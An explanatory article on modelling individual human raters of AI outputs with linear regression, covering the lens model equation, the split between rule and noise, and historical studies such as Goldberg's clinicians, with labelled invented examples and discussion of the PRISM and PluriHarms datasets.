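# Linear Models of Individual Human Raters of AI Outputs

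## What a linear model of a rater is

A linear model of a rater is a regression equation that predicts one person's judgements as a weighted sum of measured qualities of the things they judged. Psychologists began fitting such equations to the judgements of clinicians and personnel officers in the mid-twentieth century. The same method can describe people who score or compare AI outputs.

Raters mostly work in one of two formats. They read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or they read one answer and score it on a scale. Most datasets of human feedback on large language models (programs that generate text in reply to a prompt) contain only choices between two answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected scores instead, because an analyst can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse, and because a score shows how strongly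 someone prefers an answer. They acknowledge that scoring takes more thought than choosing, which adds noise, and that a 70 from one person may not mean the same as a 70 from another.

Developers use the judgements to train a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted rewards, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some newer methods train on the preferences directly, without a reward model. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena also use human judgements to rank competing systems. Both uses commonly pool the raters, by averaging or by majority vote. A model fitted to each rater separately can show what that rater rewards and how consistently, which the pooled figure does not.

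### One rater, six answers

Suppose a rater scores each of six AI answers from 0 to 100. Someone else has measured each answer's accuracy and clarity on a ten-point scale, and these two measurements are the cues. A week later the rater scores the same answers again. Specialists who have checked every claim supply the correct score for each answer. All the figures are invented.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Rater's score | Model's prediction | Residual | Score a week later | Right score |
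|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 29 | 32 | −3 | 34 | 35 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 46 | 40 | +6 | 39 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 47 | 48 | −1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 48 | 52 | −4 | 47 | 60 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 63 | 60 | +3 | 58 | 55 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 67 | 68 | −1 | 70 | 70 |

Least-squares regression picks the constant and the weights that make the squared misses add up to as little as possible. For the first set of scores the result is:

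predicted score = 10 + 6 × accuracy + 2 × clarity

The 6 and the 2 are the weights. One more point of accuracy raises the predicted score by 6, whatever the clarity. For Answer 2, the model predicts 10 + 24 + 6 = 40. The rater gave it 46, so the residual, the part of the judgement that the weighted sum doesn't account for, is +6.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. The rater's scores have a correlation of 0.96 with the equation's predictions. This correlation is the rater's linear predictability, written R_s. Its square, 0.92, is the share of the variation in the scores that the equation accounts for. R_s overstates how well the equation would predict new scores, because its three numbers were fitted to only six scores. A fairer test applies the equation to answers not used to fit it.

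The weights of 6 and 2 can be compared directly here only because both cues have the same scale and a similar spread. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) proposed a "relative weight" for comparing judges. It is the cue's weight when all variables are in standard units, multiplied by the cue's correlation with the judgements and divided by the squared R_s. The relative weights add up to one. This rater's are 0.93 for accuracy and 0.07 for clarity, a more lopsided split than 6 to 2.

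Correlated cues are a worse problem, because a regression can give weight to a cue the judge never saw. In an example that Hoffman took from a statistics textbook, one cue correlates 0.40 with the judgements and 0.707 with a second cue, which has no correlation with the judgements. The regression still gives the second cue a weight of −0.566, although its relative weight is zero. Anyone who measures the cues of AI answers after the raters have finished runs this risk.

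The second round of scores correlates 0.93 with the first, which is the rater's retest reliability. Whatever changed the scores between the two occasions is called occasion noise. Five of the six residuals from the original equation change sign with the new scores, as they would if they were noise. But the rater scores answer 4 below the equation's prediction both times, by four points and then by five. Perhaps the rater dislikes its tone, which neither cue measures. One answer is not evidence of a pattern, but misses that recur across many answers form a stable remainder, which is the part of the rater's scoring rule that the equation leaves out.

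Validity is agreement with a criterion, here the specialists' scores. The rater's first scores correlate 0.76 with the specialists' scores, and the model's predictions correlate 0.91, even though the model wasn't fitted to the specialists' scores. The rater's two largest residuals, on answers 2 and 4, both moved the rater's score further from the specialists', and the model's predictions leave those residuals out. These numbers are invented, so they show only that a model can be more valid than the rater it was fitted to. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since a rater who always rewarded the longest answer would be perfectly reliable and often wrong.

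When a rater chooses between two answers, the model applies the same weights to the differences in their features. Answers 5 and 3 are equally clear and differ by two points in accuracy, so the predicted gap is 12. A formula, usually the logistic curve, then converts the gap into a probability that the rater picks answer 5.

### Two meanings of bootstrapping

Replacing the rater's own judgements with the model's predictions is called judgemental bootstrapping. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), a review of the method in forecasting, writes the equation in the same form as above and stresses that the left-hand side is the expert's forecasts, not the actual outcomes. The psychologist Robyn Dawes coined the term, after the idea that forecasters can lift themselves by their own bootstraps. Armstrong calls the name unfortunate because statisticians already use the word for something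 else.

Kirk and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in their ranking of language models. They drew 1,000 new samples from their data, recalculated the ranking on each, and used the variation in the results to put intervals around the ranking. This procedure doesn't model any rater, although one could use it to estimate how uncertain a rater's weights are.

### Where the method comes from

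A linear model can describe a rater's judgments accurately even when those judgments are poor. In the earliest case that Armstrong reports, a study Hughes published in 1917, experts rated 500 ears of corn for expected yield. Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, drew on the study in 1923 to argue that mental work could be studied as systematically as manual work. A model of a typical expert matched the experts' ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The model's weights showed that this was because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

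The theory came from research on perception. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe how the psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a person using imperfect cues to infer something they cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather. The cues act as a lens between the thing and the judgement. In the model's diagram, one side shows how each cue relates to the truth, and the other shows how each cue relates to the judgement. They add that Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider had the idea of the lens first but was not interested in measurement.

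In 1955, Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond applied the lens model to clinicians. Ten clinicians had estimated the IQ of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests, and Hammond related their estimates to four scores from those tests. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how he fitted an equation to each clinician's estimates for 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between the predicted and actual estimates was 0.85. This is a much better test than the six-answer example, because the equations were not fitted to the second group of patients.

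Hammond's paper also covered a case in which a medic and a psychologist judged how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. No right answer was available, so he could only compare the two clinicians' equations with each other. According to Dhami and Mumpower, studies that model only the judge have since become the most common kind. Much of the rating of AI outputs falls into this category, because nobody has the correct score for an answer about abortion, for example.

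Hoffman cautioned that an equation may predict every judgement without showing how the judge reached it. He borrowed the word "paramorphic" for this from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share a chemical formula but differ in crystal structure. A chemist who knows only the formula can predict a good deal about the mineral but can't tell which of the two it is. In Hoffman's example, if X + Y (for positive values) predicts a judge's scores, then so does the square root of X² + 2XY + Y², and no one can tell from the scores which of the two the judge "used".

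In one of Hoffman's cases, a psychologist who rated people's sociability from personality profiles explained that he looked for patterns, with some scales counting only in pairs and only when extreme. A model built to that description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That may be so, but the result fits equally well with his own warning that a weighted sum can closely match ratings produced by a process that involves no adding. Hammond was slower to distinguish the model from the process. In 1964 he and his co-authors called clinicians' inferences nearly identical to multiple regression, and in 1996 he counted his emphasis on regression among his sins.

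Personnel researchers at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas reached the same equation while trying to help the Air Force assign people to jobs so as to maximise the total value of the assignments. Nobody could say how valuable a given person would be in a given job, but the counsellors who made the assignments presumably had some idea. The researchers fitted regressions to the counsellors' decisions and used the predictions as the missing values. They called this method policy capturing. Joe Ward, a member of the group, describes the work in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022).

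The largest early application, described in *Selecting a Harem-And Other Applications of the Policy-Capturing Model* (Christal, 1967), had the same purpose. A board of 22 colonels set the proper rank for 3,575 officer jobs, with five colonels grading each job independently. Christal's laboratory tried nearly 200 variables over eight months and settled on nine, whose weighted sum correlated 0.92 with the board's grades. The Air Force could then grade its remaining jobs by formula. However, the equation describes the board's pooled judgement rather than any one colonel's.

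### What a rater model is for

One use of the model is to measure a rater's consistency. A high R_s means that the rater applies nearly the same weights from one answer to the next. An analyst can compute R_s without asking the rater to score any answer twice. A low R_s may mean that the rater is erratic, or that the rater follows a steady rule that the cues or the linear form don't capture.

Repeated ratings help show how much of the variation a linear model misses is noise and how much is repeatable. Hoffman had two judges estimate the intelligence of the same 100 people twice, several days apart, from nine pieces of information. A weighted sum of that information correlated 0.948 with the first judge's estimates and 0.829 with the second's, and the judges' retest reliabilities were 0.876 and 0.836. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the judge's reliability gives an estimate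 of what the correlation would be without noise. For the first judge, the result is about 1 (slightly above it, which sampling error allows), so the weighted sum captured all the repeatable variation. For the second, it is 0.907, so the weighted sum missed about 18 per cent of the repeatable variation. When there is also a criterion to compare the ratings with, the lens model equation of 1964 extends this analysis to accuracy.

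The model can also replace the rater, or help correct the rater's scores by flagging those that differ most from its predictions. Goldberg (1970) argued in *Man Versus Model of Man* that boredom, fatigue and distraction add random error to judgements, which can only make them less accurate, and that an equation has no such error. An equation may also miss some of the rater's valid judgement, so the net effect has to be tested. For the clinicians Goldberg studied, the gain generally outweighed the loss. Armstrong recommends the method where judgements are unreliable but have some validity, and where good data on outcomes are lacking. He also notes that it can backfire when raters are biased. For example, journal reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings, and a model of a reviewer would apply that bias every time, so researchers with such findings are better off with inconsistent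 reviewers.

### Two datasets with identifiable raters

Fitting a separate equation for each person requires many judgements from that person. As a rough guide, Armstrong suggests at least 20 cases if the researcher can construct them so that the cues do not correlate, and more than 100 if the cases come from real life. The dataset must also record who gave each score.

The PRISM dataset identifies each rater by a pseudonymous identifier. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through an online platform in late 2023. Participants talked with language models about whatever they liked, about their values, or about something controversial in their community. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number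 from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers to each further message.

The result is 68,371 scored answers, or about 46 for each person recruited. By Armstrong's guide, that is a small sample for fitting each rater a separate equation with more than a few cues. Since participants wrote their own prompts, two raters seldom scored the same answer, so it is hard to tell a harsh rater from one who was shown poor answers. Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the data provide little evidence of how raters treat long answers.

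*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite design, in which 100 people all scored the same small set of 150 texts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, giving 15,000 ratings. Differences between raters therefore cannot come from different material, and 150 judgements per person meet Armstrong's guide. Li and colleagues also used language models to measure dozens of features of each text, which can serve as ready-made cues. These include the kinds of harmful action and effect the text might lead to and the human values at stake.

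The texts, however, are requests that a user might send to an AI system, not answers from one. Li and colleagues also selected them to over-represent borderline cases, with nearly two-thirds in the middle three of eleven intended levels of harm. When scores bunch in the middle of a scale, a regression has less variation to explain, so a rater may well look less predictable on these texts than on an ordinary mix of requests. PluriHarms has one score per rater and text, and PRISM has one score per answer, so neither dataset can be used to estimate retest reliability.

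## Theory: separating a rater's rule from noise

An analyst needs one round of ratings to fit an equation to a rater. With a second round, the analyst can calculate how much of what the equation misses is stable remainder and how much is noise. If a criterion is also available, the analyst can work out whether the equation would predict it more accurately than the rater's own scores do.

### Fitting the equation

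Modeling a rater starts with a list of cues. Armstrong advises including everything the expert might use, and asking several experts, because people don't always know what influences them. His example is an interviewer who thinks she is judging job skills but also responds to the candidate's height, looks and accent. For AI answers, the list would include length, formatting and tone, as well as the factual errors a rater would readily mention. The list still has to be short, because Armstrong says regression seldom works well with more than five variables.

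Armstrong would also discard any cue whose weight has the opposite sign from the one the expert believes is correct. That is reasonable for building a usable forecasting formula, but in a study of what a rater rewards, it would remove some of the most useful results, such as finding that a rater who claims to prefer short answers gives higher scores to long ones.

The next step is to measure the cues, preferably by counting. Armstrong cites a study of highway engineers in which models built on objective measures were more accurate than models built on subjective ones. The rater should not do the measuring, because a general liking for an answer could affect both the cue measurements and the score. Some cues also need recoding before a straight line can fit them. Armstrong gives the example of hiring new PhDs, where having no publications is a bad sign but having a great many may raise doubts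 about the quality of the papers. He suggests two yes-or-no variables, one for having published at all and one for having published more than six papers. Answer length could likewise be split into "too short" and "too long".

The cues should vary independently of one another where possible. The reason lies in the standard error of a weight, which is the typical size of its sampling error. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, sets out what it depends on:

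standard error = (SD of judgements ÷ SD of cue) × √[(1 − R_s²) ÷ ((1 − R_x²) × (m − k − 1))]

Here SD is the standard deviation, m is the number of judgements, and k is the number of cues. R_x² is the share of this cue's variation that the other cues predict. As R_x² approaches 1, the standard error grows without limit.

Yang, Thompson and colleagues ran into this problem in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* (2013). They asked 97 nurses to judge from five vital signs whether patients were at risk of deteriorating, using cases from real hospital records. In the 20 cases they sampled, the other four signs predicted 82 per cent of the variation in the patient's level of consciousness. By the formula, that makes the standard error of its weight 2.4 times as large as it would be for an uncorrelated cue. Yang and colleagues left level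 of consciousness out of their models.

An analyst can often edit an AI answer to change one feature while keeping others fixed, for example by padding it without changing its facts. But the edited answers must still look like real ones. Yang and colleagues had nurses judge the same cases twice, once on paper and once with a computerised mannequin in a mock ward, and the nurses were less accurate with the mannequin. Weights fitted to judgments of artificial material may therefore describe a rater's ordinary work poorly.

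The number of judgements needed depends on what the equation is for. Yang and colleagues quote a textbook rule of 5 to 10 cases per cue. Beckstead takes an example from the same textbook with six cues and 30 cases, in which one cue has a weight of 0.267 and a standard error of 0.146. The weight fails the usual significance test, but this doesn't show that the judge ignored the cue, because the test would detect a true weight of 0.267 only 42 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives roughly 80 per cent for about 60 cases.

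Counting the significant cues can therefore mislead badly. In a 1978 study that Beckstead re-examined, seven livestock judges appeared to use 10.1 cues on average when they rated 128 pigs described to them, but only 0.9 when they rated eight photographs twice. The original researchers attributed the difference to correlations among the cues in the photographs. Yet in 35 of Beckstead's 77 comparisons, the cue had a larger estimated effect on the ratings of the photographs than on the ratings of the described pigs. Estimates from 16 ratings tend to be too large, so the judges may have used fewer cues for the photographs, but the significance tests don't establish that they did. Armstrong reports that an equation's predictions depend little on the exact weights once the cues and their directions are right, so precision matters less if the equation is only going to replace the judge.

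The analyst needs to test the regression on answers that were not used to fit it. With six cues (k) and 30 judgements (m), a rater who assigned scores at random would still produce an R_s² of about 0.21 on average, because the value expected by chance is k ÷ (m − 1). Analysts usually fit the equation to part of the data, predict the scores for the rest, and repeat until every answer has been held out. The correlation between these predictions and the actual scores is the out-of-sample R_s. Beckstead regards prediction of new cases as the true test of competing models.

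Repeats have to be planned at the start. Yang and colleagues put five repeated patients into each set of 25 to check consistency. When an answer appears twice, both copies should go in the same set, either fitting or testing. Otherwise the test includes an answer that was used to fit the weights.

### Choices between two answers

For a choice between answers A and B, the logistic regression on the differences in cues is:

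probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D))

D = b₁ × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) + b₂ × (clarity of A − clarity of B)

These weights differ in meaning from weights fitted to scores. Suppose the rater forms a momentary value for each answer, equal to a weighted sum of its cues plus a random part, and picks the answer with the higher value. If the difference between the two random parts follows a logistic distribution with scale s, the formula above holds with b = w ÷ s, where w is the weight in the rater's own valuation. The data determine only this ratio, not w and s separately.

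The invented rater in the six-answer example gave accuracy a weight of 6 and clarity a weight of 2, which put answer 5 ahead of answer 3 by 12 points. If s is 6, D is 2 and the rater picks answer 5 about 88 per cent of the time. If s doubles to 12, D falls to 1 and the rater picks answer 5 only 73 per cent of the time. But a rater with the original noise who cares half as much about both qualities, with weights of 3 and 1, also picks answer 5 73 per cent of the time. These two raters can't be told apart from their choices alone.

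Repeating the pairs doesn't solve this, because the chance of making the same choice twice depends on the same ratio. Repeats can show how much of s is noise, though. Some of it may be a steady preference for a quality that nobody measured, which would recur when the pair is repeated. To learn how strong a rater's preferences are, the analyst needs another kind of response, such as scores.

Raw logistic weights for accuracy therefore should not be compared between raters. The ratio of two weights within one rater is safe to compare because s cancels out, and here it is 3 to 1 for all three versions of the rater. Ordinary regression on scores doesn't have this problem, because extra noise makes the weights less precise and lowers R_s but doesn't shrink the weights.

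Logistic regression also fails when a rater is very consistent. If someone picks the more accurate answer every time, the best-fitting weight on accuracy is infinite, and the software reports a huge number with a huge standard error. Yang and colleagues found large standard errors for many of the nurses they studied, who gave yes-or-no answers. Shrinking each rater's weights towards the average rater's keeps them finite.

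### Splitting the variation in scores

The score that a rater gives an answer on one occasion can be written as a sum:

score = L + S + N

L is the prediction of the best-fitting weighted sum of cues. S is anything else about the answer that raises or lowers this rater's score every time, and N is whatever differs between occasions. Least squares makes S uncorrelated with L. The derivation assumes that N is unrelated to both, unrelated from one occasion to the next, and equally variable on each. The variances of uncorrelated parts add, so

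variance of scores = V_L + V_S + V_N

Dividing V_L by the total variance gives R_s². The two rounds of scores have L and S in common but not N, so their covariance is V_L + V_S, and the retest reliability is that sum divided by the total. Subtraction supplies the rest. For a rater with a reliability of 0.70 and an R_s² of 0.45, the split is:

| Part of the variation | Formula | Share |
|---|---|---|
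| Linear share | R_s² | 45% |
| Stable remainder | reliability − R_s² | 25% |
| Occasion noise | 1 − reliability | 30% |

The equation leaves 55 per cent of the variation in this rater's scores unexplained, and nearly half of that is repeatable. It explains 0.45 ÷ 0.70, or 64 per cent, of the repeatable variation.

The same algebra sets a ceiling on R_s. Since V_S cannot be negative, R_s² cannot exceed the reliability, so R_s cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. For this rater the ceiling is √0.70, or 0.84, and the actual R_s is 0.67. An equation could correlate 0.84 with scores that correlate only 0.70 with each other because its predictions contain no occasion noise, whereas retest reliability compares two noisy sets of scores.

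The highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with a judge's responses is the square root of the judge's reliability. Goldberg summed up ten years of research by writing that a linear equation could often predict a judge's responses at about the level of the judge's own reliability. An equation that predicts this well still leaves some of the judge's consistent behavior unexplained. If reliability and R_s are both 0.80, the linear model explains 64 per cent of the variance in the judge's responses, noise accounts for 20 per cent, and the remaining 16 per cent is stable variance that the model misses.

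Without repeated ratings of the same outputs, the analyst can compute the linear share but cannot tell how much of the remainder comes from the rater's rule and how much is noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, gives the corresponding result for benchmarks. Unless a language model answers each question more than once, its particular strength on one question cannot be distinguished from random variation.

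### What the split assumes

Memory is the most obvious threat, because a rater who remembers giving an answer 70 may give it 70 again without reading it properly. Suppose the rater's reliability would be 0.60 without memory, and remembered scores raise the correlation between rounds to 0.70. With the same R_s², the analyst reports a stable remainder of 25 per cent and noise of 30 per cent, when the correct figures are 15 and 40. A longer gap between rounds weakens memory, but it also gives the rater time to adopt a different rule, and the analyst would count that change as noise.

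Errors can also recur for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Modeling sequential context effects in judgment analysis*, experts' judgements shifted towards their previous responses, independently of the cues. If a rater sees the answers in the same order both times, some of these shifts may recur and look like a stable preference. Shuffling the order for the second round prevents this.

The R_s² in the split should come from held-out answers, because the in-sample figure includes variation that the equation matched by chance, which makes the stable remainder look too small. When data are scarce, however, the held-out figure makes the remainder look too large, because badly estimated weights predict new answers worse than the rater's true weights would. With few judgements, reporting both figures is sensible, since the true value probably lies between them.

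Raters also need to score the same answers for their splits between rule and noise to be comparable, because each part is a share of a total variance that depends on the answers. For example, if a rater's rule produces a variance of 70 on a varied batch of answers and noise adds 30, the reliability is 0.70. On a batch of more similar answers, the rule might produce a variance of only 35. With the same noise, the reliability falls to 35 ÷ 65, or 0.54. If two equally careful raters each scored one of these batches, an analyst comparing their reliabilities would wrongly conclude that one was more careful.

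### What a low R_s can mean

Researchers often call R_s "consistency". Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, call it "response consistency", and Yang and colleagues call it "cognitive control". R_s falls when a judge uses the cues less consistently, as Hall and Oppenheimer (2015) write in *Error Parsing*, but it also falls when a judge consistently follows a rule that the weighted sum doesn't capture.

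An R_s² of 0.45 is compatible with any reliability from 0.45 to 1. If the reliability is 0.45, all the variance that the equation leaves unexplained is noise. If it is 1, the rater has no noise and would give each answer the same score a second time, but follows a rule that the weighted sum only partly captures.

Such rules can be simple. Suppose a rater passes answers that are both accurate and clear, and fails all others. If half the answers are accurate, half are clear, and the two qualities are unrelated, the best weighted sum reaches an R_s of 0.82, even though the rater applies the rule with complete consistency. A rater who likes answers of about 200 words and marks down longer and shorter ones equally could have an R_s of zero on length if the lengths are spread evenly around 200. The weights also become harder to interpret. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if the process behind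 a judgement isn't additive, the relative importance of a single cue may be difficult or impossible to assess.

A high R_s is more informative than a low one. Reliability cannot be lower than R_s², so the analyst can conclude without a retest that a rater with an out-of-sample R_s of 0.95 has a reliability of at least 0.90 on those answers. When R_s is low, the analyst can add cues or curves and see whether held-out prediction improves. An improvement means the equation had been missing part of the rule. Otherwise, the low R_s might be due to noise or to a quality that nobody has thought of measuring.

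### The lens model equation

When the right answers (the criterion) are known, the analyst can fit a second regression that predicts them from the same cues. Comparing the two regressions breaks the rater's accuracy into parts. For this, Goldberg uses a version of Tucker's 1964 equation, which reworked an earlier one by Hammond and his co-authors.

To derive it, put the rater's judgements Y_s and the criterion values Y_e in standard units, so that each has a variance of 1. Then split each into the regression's prediction and a residual:

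Y_s = P_s + Z_s

Y_e = P_e + Z_e

With variances of 1, the correlation between Y_s and Y_e equals their covariance, which has four terms:

r_a = cov(P_s, P_e) + cov(P_s, Z_e) + cov(Z_s, P_e) + cov(Z_s, Z_e)

Least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue in the regression, and therefore with any weighted sum of those cues. Both regressions use the same cues, so the two middle terms are zero. The predictions have standard deviations of R_s and R_e, and the residuals have standard deviations of √(1 − R_s²) and √(1 − R_e²). A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, which gives:

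r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

| Term | Meaning | Needs a criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Validity (also called achievement): the correlation between the rater's judgements and the criterion | Yes |
| R_s | Linear predictability of the rater: the correlation between the judgements and the rater model's predictions | No |
| R_e | Linear predictability of the criterion: the correlation between the right answers and the best weighted sum of the cues | Yes |
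| G | Matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions | Yes |
| C | The correlation between the residuals of the two regressions | Yes |

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, call the equation a precise mathematical identity. It holds for any process the rater uses if both regressions are fitted by least squares to the same cues and cases. The equation is only approximate on held-out cases, where the middle terms may not be zero. It also fails for logistic regression, whose predicted probabilities are nonlinear functions of the cues. Yang and colleagues therefore used a longer version with two extra correlations, each between one model's predictions and the other model's residuals.

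For the six invented answers, regressing the specialists' scores on accuracy and clarity gives weights of 6.4 and 1.9, almost the same as the rater's 6 and 2, so G is above 0.99. R_e is 0.91 and R_s is 0.96, which makes the first term 0.87. The rater's validity was only 0.76 because C is −0.99. When the specialists scored an answer higher than their equation predicts, the rater tended to score it lower than the rater's own equation predicts. Such an extreme value arose by chance because the example has only six made-up answers, and it exaggerates the benefit of replacing this rater with a model.

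C measures whether the rater knows something that the weighted sum leaves out. Karelaia and Hogarth explain that it can differ from zero if the analyst has omitted a variable or if people use the cues in a nonlinear way. In the tasks they reviewed, C averaged 0.03 when the experimenter gave people the cue values and 0.13 when people had to infer them. They take the gap as a sign that people who inferred the cues were using information the researchers hadn't modelled. Raters of AI outputs also have to infer the cues, since they read whole answers rather than a list of measurements.

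Hall and Oppenheimer point out that G also reflects the correlations between cues, which can matter more than the judge's weights. Suppose the truth depends only on accuracy and a rater attends only to clarity. G is zero if the two are uncorrelated across the answers, but 0.9 if they correlate at 0.9, which makes the rater seem to know the subject well.

Subtracting 20 points from every score leaves all five correlations unchanged, so none of the terms shows whether a rater is too harsh. Hall and Oppenheimer propose measuring errors in the original units instead. Inconsistency, for example, can be measured as the average distance between a person's estimates and the predictions of that person's model. They asked 109 people, recruited online, to estimate the value of 25 used cars, once from two cues and once from three. With the third cue, inconsistency rose from $1,530 to $3,217 when measured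 in dollars but fell from 0.38 to 0.28 when measured as 1 − R_s². Since the two measures can disagree in this way, dollars (or points) seem the better choice if somebody is going to act on the number itself.

### When the model is more valid than the rater

Suppose the rater model's predictions now take the place of the rater's judgements. Their covariance with the criterion is G × R_e × R_s, and their standard deviation is R_s, so their validity is G × R_e. The same result comes from setting R_s to 1 in the lens model equation, which is how *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* presents it. Subtracting the rater's validity gives the gain from using the model:

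gain = G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

The first product is the validity the rater loses by not following the weighted sum, and the second is the validity the rater gains from departures that happen to be right. The model is more valid than the rater when the first product exceeds the second. If C is zero or negative and G × R_e is positive, the model is more valid than any rater whose R_s is below 1. The model is also more valid if a weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion perfectly, because the rater's departures then cannot add validity.

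Goldberg's 29 clinicians, who diagnosed patients from test profiles, provide real values. Their means were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for R_e, 0.77 for R_s and 0.08 for C:

0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072

0.08 × 0.888 × 0.638 = 0.045

The difference is 0.027, and Goldberg reports an average gain of 0.028. A small gap is expected because he rounded his figures to two decimals, and multiplying averages doesn't give quite the same answer as averaging 29 separate products. With the other values fixed, the model stays ahead as long as C is below about 0.13, which is not far above the clinicians' mean of 0.08.

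Retest data sharpen the condition. Occasion noise has nothing to do with the right answer, so apart from chance it cannot contribute to C. Only the stable remainder can. If ρ stands for the correlation between the stable remainder and the criterion's residuals, the model is more valid when

G × R_e × (1 − R_s) > ρ × √(1 − R_e²) × √(reliability − R_s²)

For the rater with 45 per cent linear share, 25 per cent stable remainder and 30 per cent noise, if G is 0.8 and R_e is 0.6, the left side is 0.158 and the right side is 0.4 × ρ. The model therefore outperforms the rater unless ρ is more than about 0.4. If the rater's reliability were 0.45, there would be no stable remainder, and the model would outperform the rater regardless of the criterion's residuals.

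The size of ρ depends on which cues the analyst measures. If the analyst measures only length, formatting and tone, but the rater also notices whether the answer is true, the rater's most valuable knowledge falls into the stable remainder. A model that drops the remainder could easily be worse than the rater. If the cues include a careful count of factual errors, the remainder is more likely to be personal taste, and dropping it would lose little.

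### Rating without a right answer

For many AI outputs no criterion is available, so r_a, R_e, G and C cannot be computed. The analyst can still estimate the rater's weights and R_s, and, with repeated ratings, the full variance split. None of these measures accuracy. Among Goldberg's clinicians, R_s was unrelated to accuracy.

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) nevertheless recommends applying the method "blindly" when the criterion is missing or vague. It puts psychologically plausible values into the condition for a positive gain and concludes that models improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. This conclusion depends on what the missing terms usually are, and it is less secure for AI outputs, where the analyst chooses the cues after the fact and may have left out the most important one. It also requires G × R_e to be positive,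 which excludes raters whose linear models correlate negatively with the truth.

An analyst who has no criterion can use a second rater in its place. Karelaia and Hogarth left such studies out of their review, but researchers studying conflict have used this approach, and the algebra is the same. Agreement between two raters equals G × R_1 × R_2 plus a residual term, where R_1 and R_2 are the raters' linear predictabilities and G is now the correlation between their two models' predictions. Goldberg mentions that the psychologist James Naylor and his collaborators had proposed using this correlation, rather than the correlation between the actual ratings, to measure whether two raters share a policy.

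G and the correlation between two raters' scores can differ a great deal. If two raters apply identical weights, each has an R_s of 0.67, and their residuals are unrelated, G is 1 but their scores correlate only 0.45. Even if they also had the same stable remainder, and each had a reliability of 0.70, their scores would correlate no higher than 0.70. Someone who saw only the 0.45 might conclude that the two people wanted different things from an AI system, although they reward the measured qualities in the same proportions.

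## Experiments with a known right answer

According to the lens model equation, a model of a rater is more accurate than the rater if removing the rater's noise increases accuracy more than discarding some of the rater's knowledge reduces it. Researchers can measure both effects when the right answer is known, as with a diagnosis, a bankruptcy or a student's later grades. In most of the tasks studied, the models were more accurate than the people, usually by a small margin.

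### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg reanalysed ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated the same 861 psychiatric patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, which was treated as the right answer. The clinicians worked from 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, each showing how closely a patient's answers resembled those of people with a particular disorder. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the difference between psychotic and neurotic patients lay in patterns among the scores, in which case a weighted sum of the scores should do badly.

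Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's ratings, using the 11 scores as cues and without using the diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their models' predictions correlated 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 (86 per cent) were more accurate than the clinician they were fitted to. The largest gain in correlation was 0.07 and the largest loss was 0.01.

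A regression fitted directly to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46, and a simple formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44. The average gain of 0.03 from modelling the typical clinician closed only about a sixth of the gap between the clinician and the regression.

Goldberg also fitted the models to a seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest, where 79 per cent were more accurate than the clinicians they modelled. When he fitted them to a tenth of the profiles, or 86 cases, 72 per cent were more accurate, and the average gain in accuracy was 0.02. He repeated the test on the 200 patients from the setting where the clinicians had done best. All 29 models were more accurate than their clinicians when fitted to the whole group. When he fitted the 11 weights to only 33 profiles, 62 per cent were still more accurate, by an average of 0.01.

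The clinicians and cues were the same across the seven groups of patients, but whether the models outperformed the clinicians varied by group. In one group of 181 patients, the clinicians had a mean validity of 0.20 and their models 0.13. The models matched the best weighted sum poorly there (G was 0.24, compared with 0.68 for all patients together), and the clinicians' departures from their own weighted sums were unusually well founded (C was 0.19, compared with 0.08).

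### Averaging the clinicians

Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings of each patient. This average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical clinician or the typical model. A model of the average correlated 0.33.

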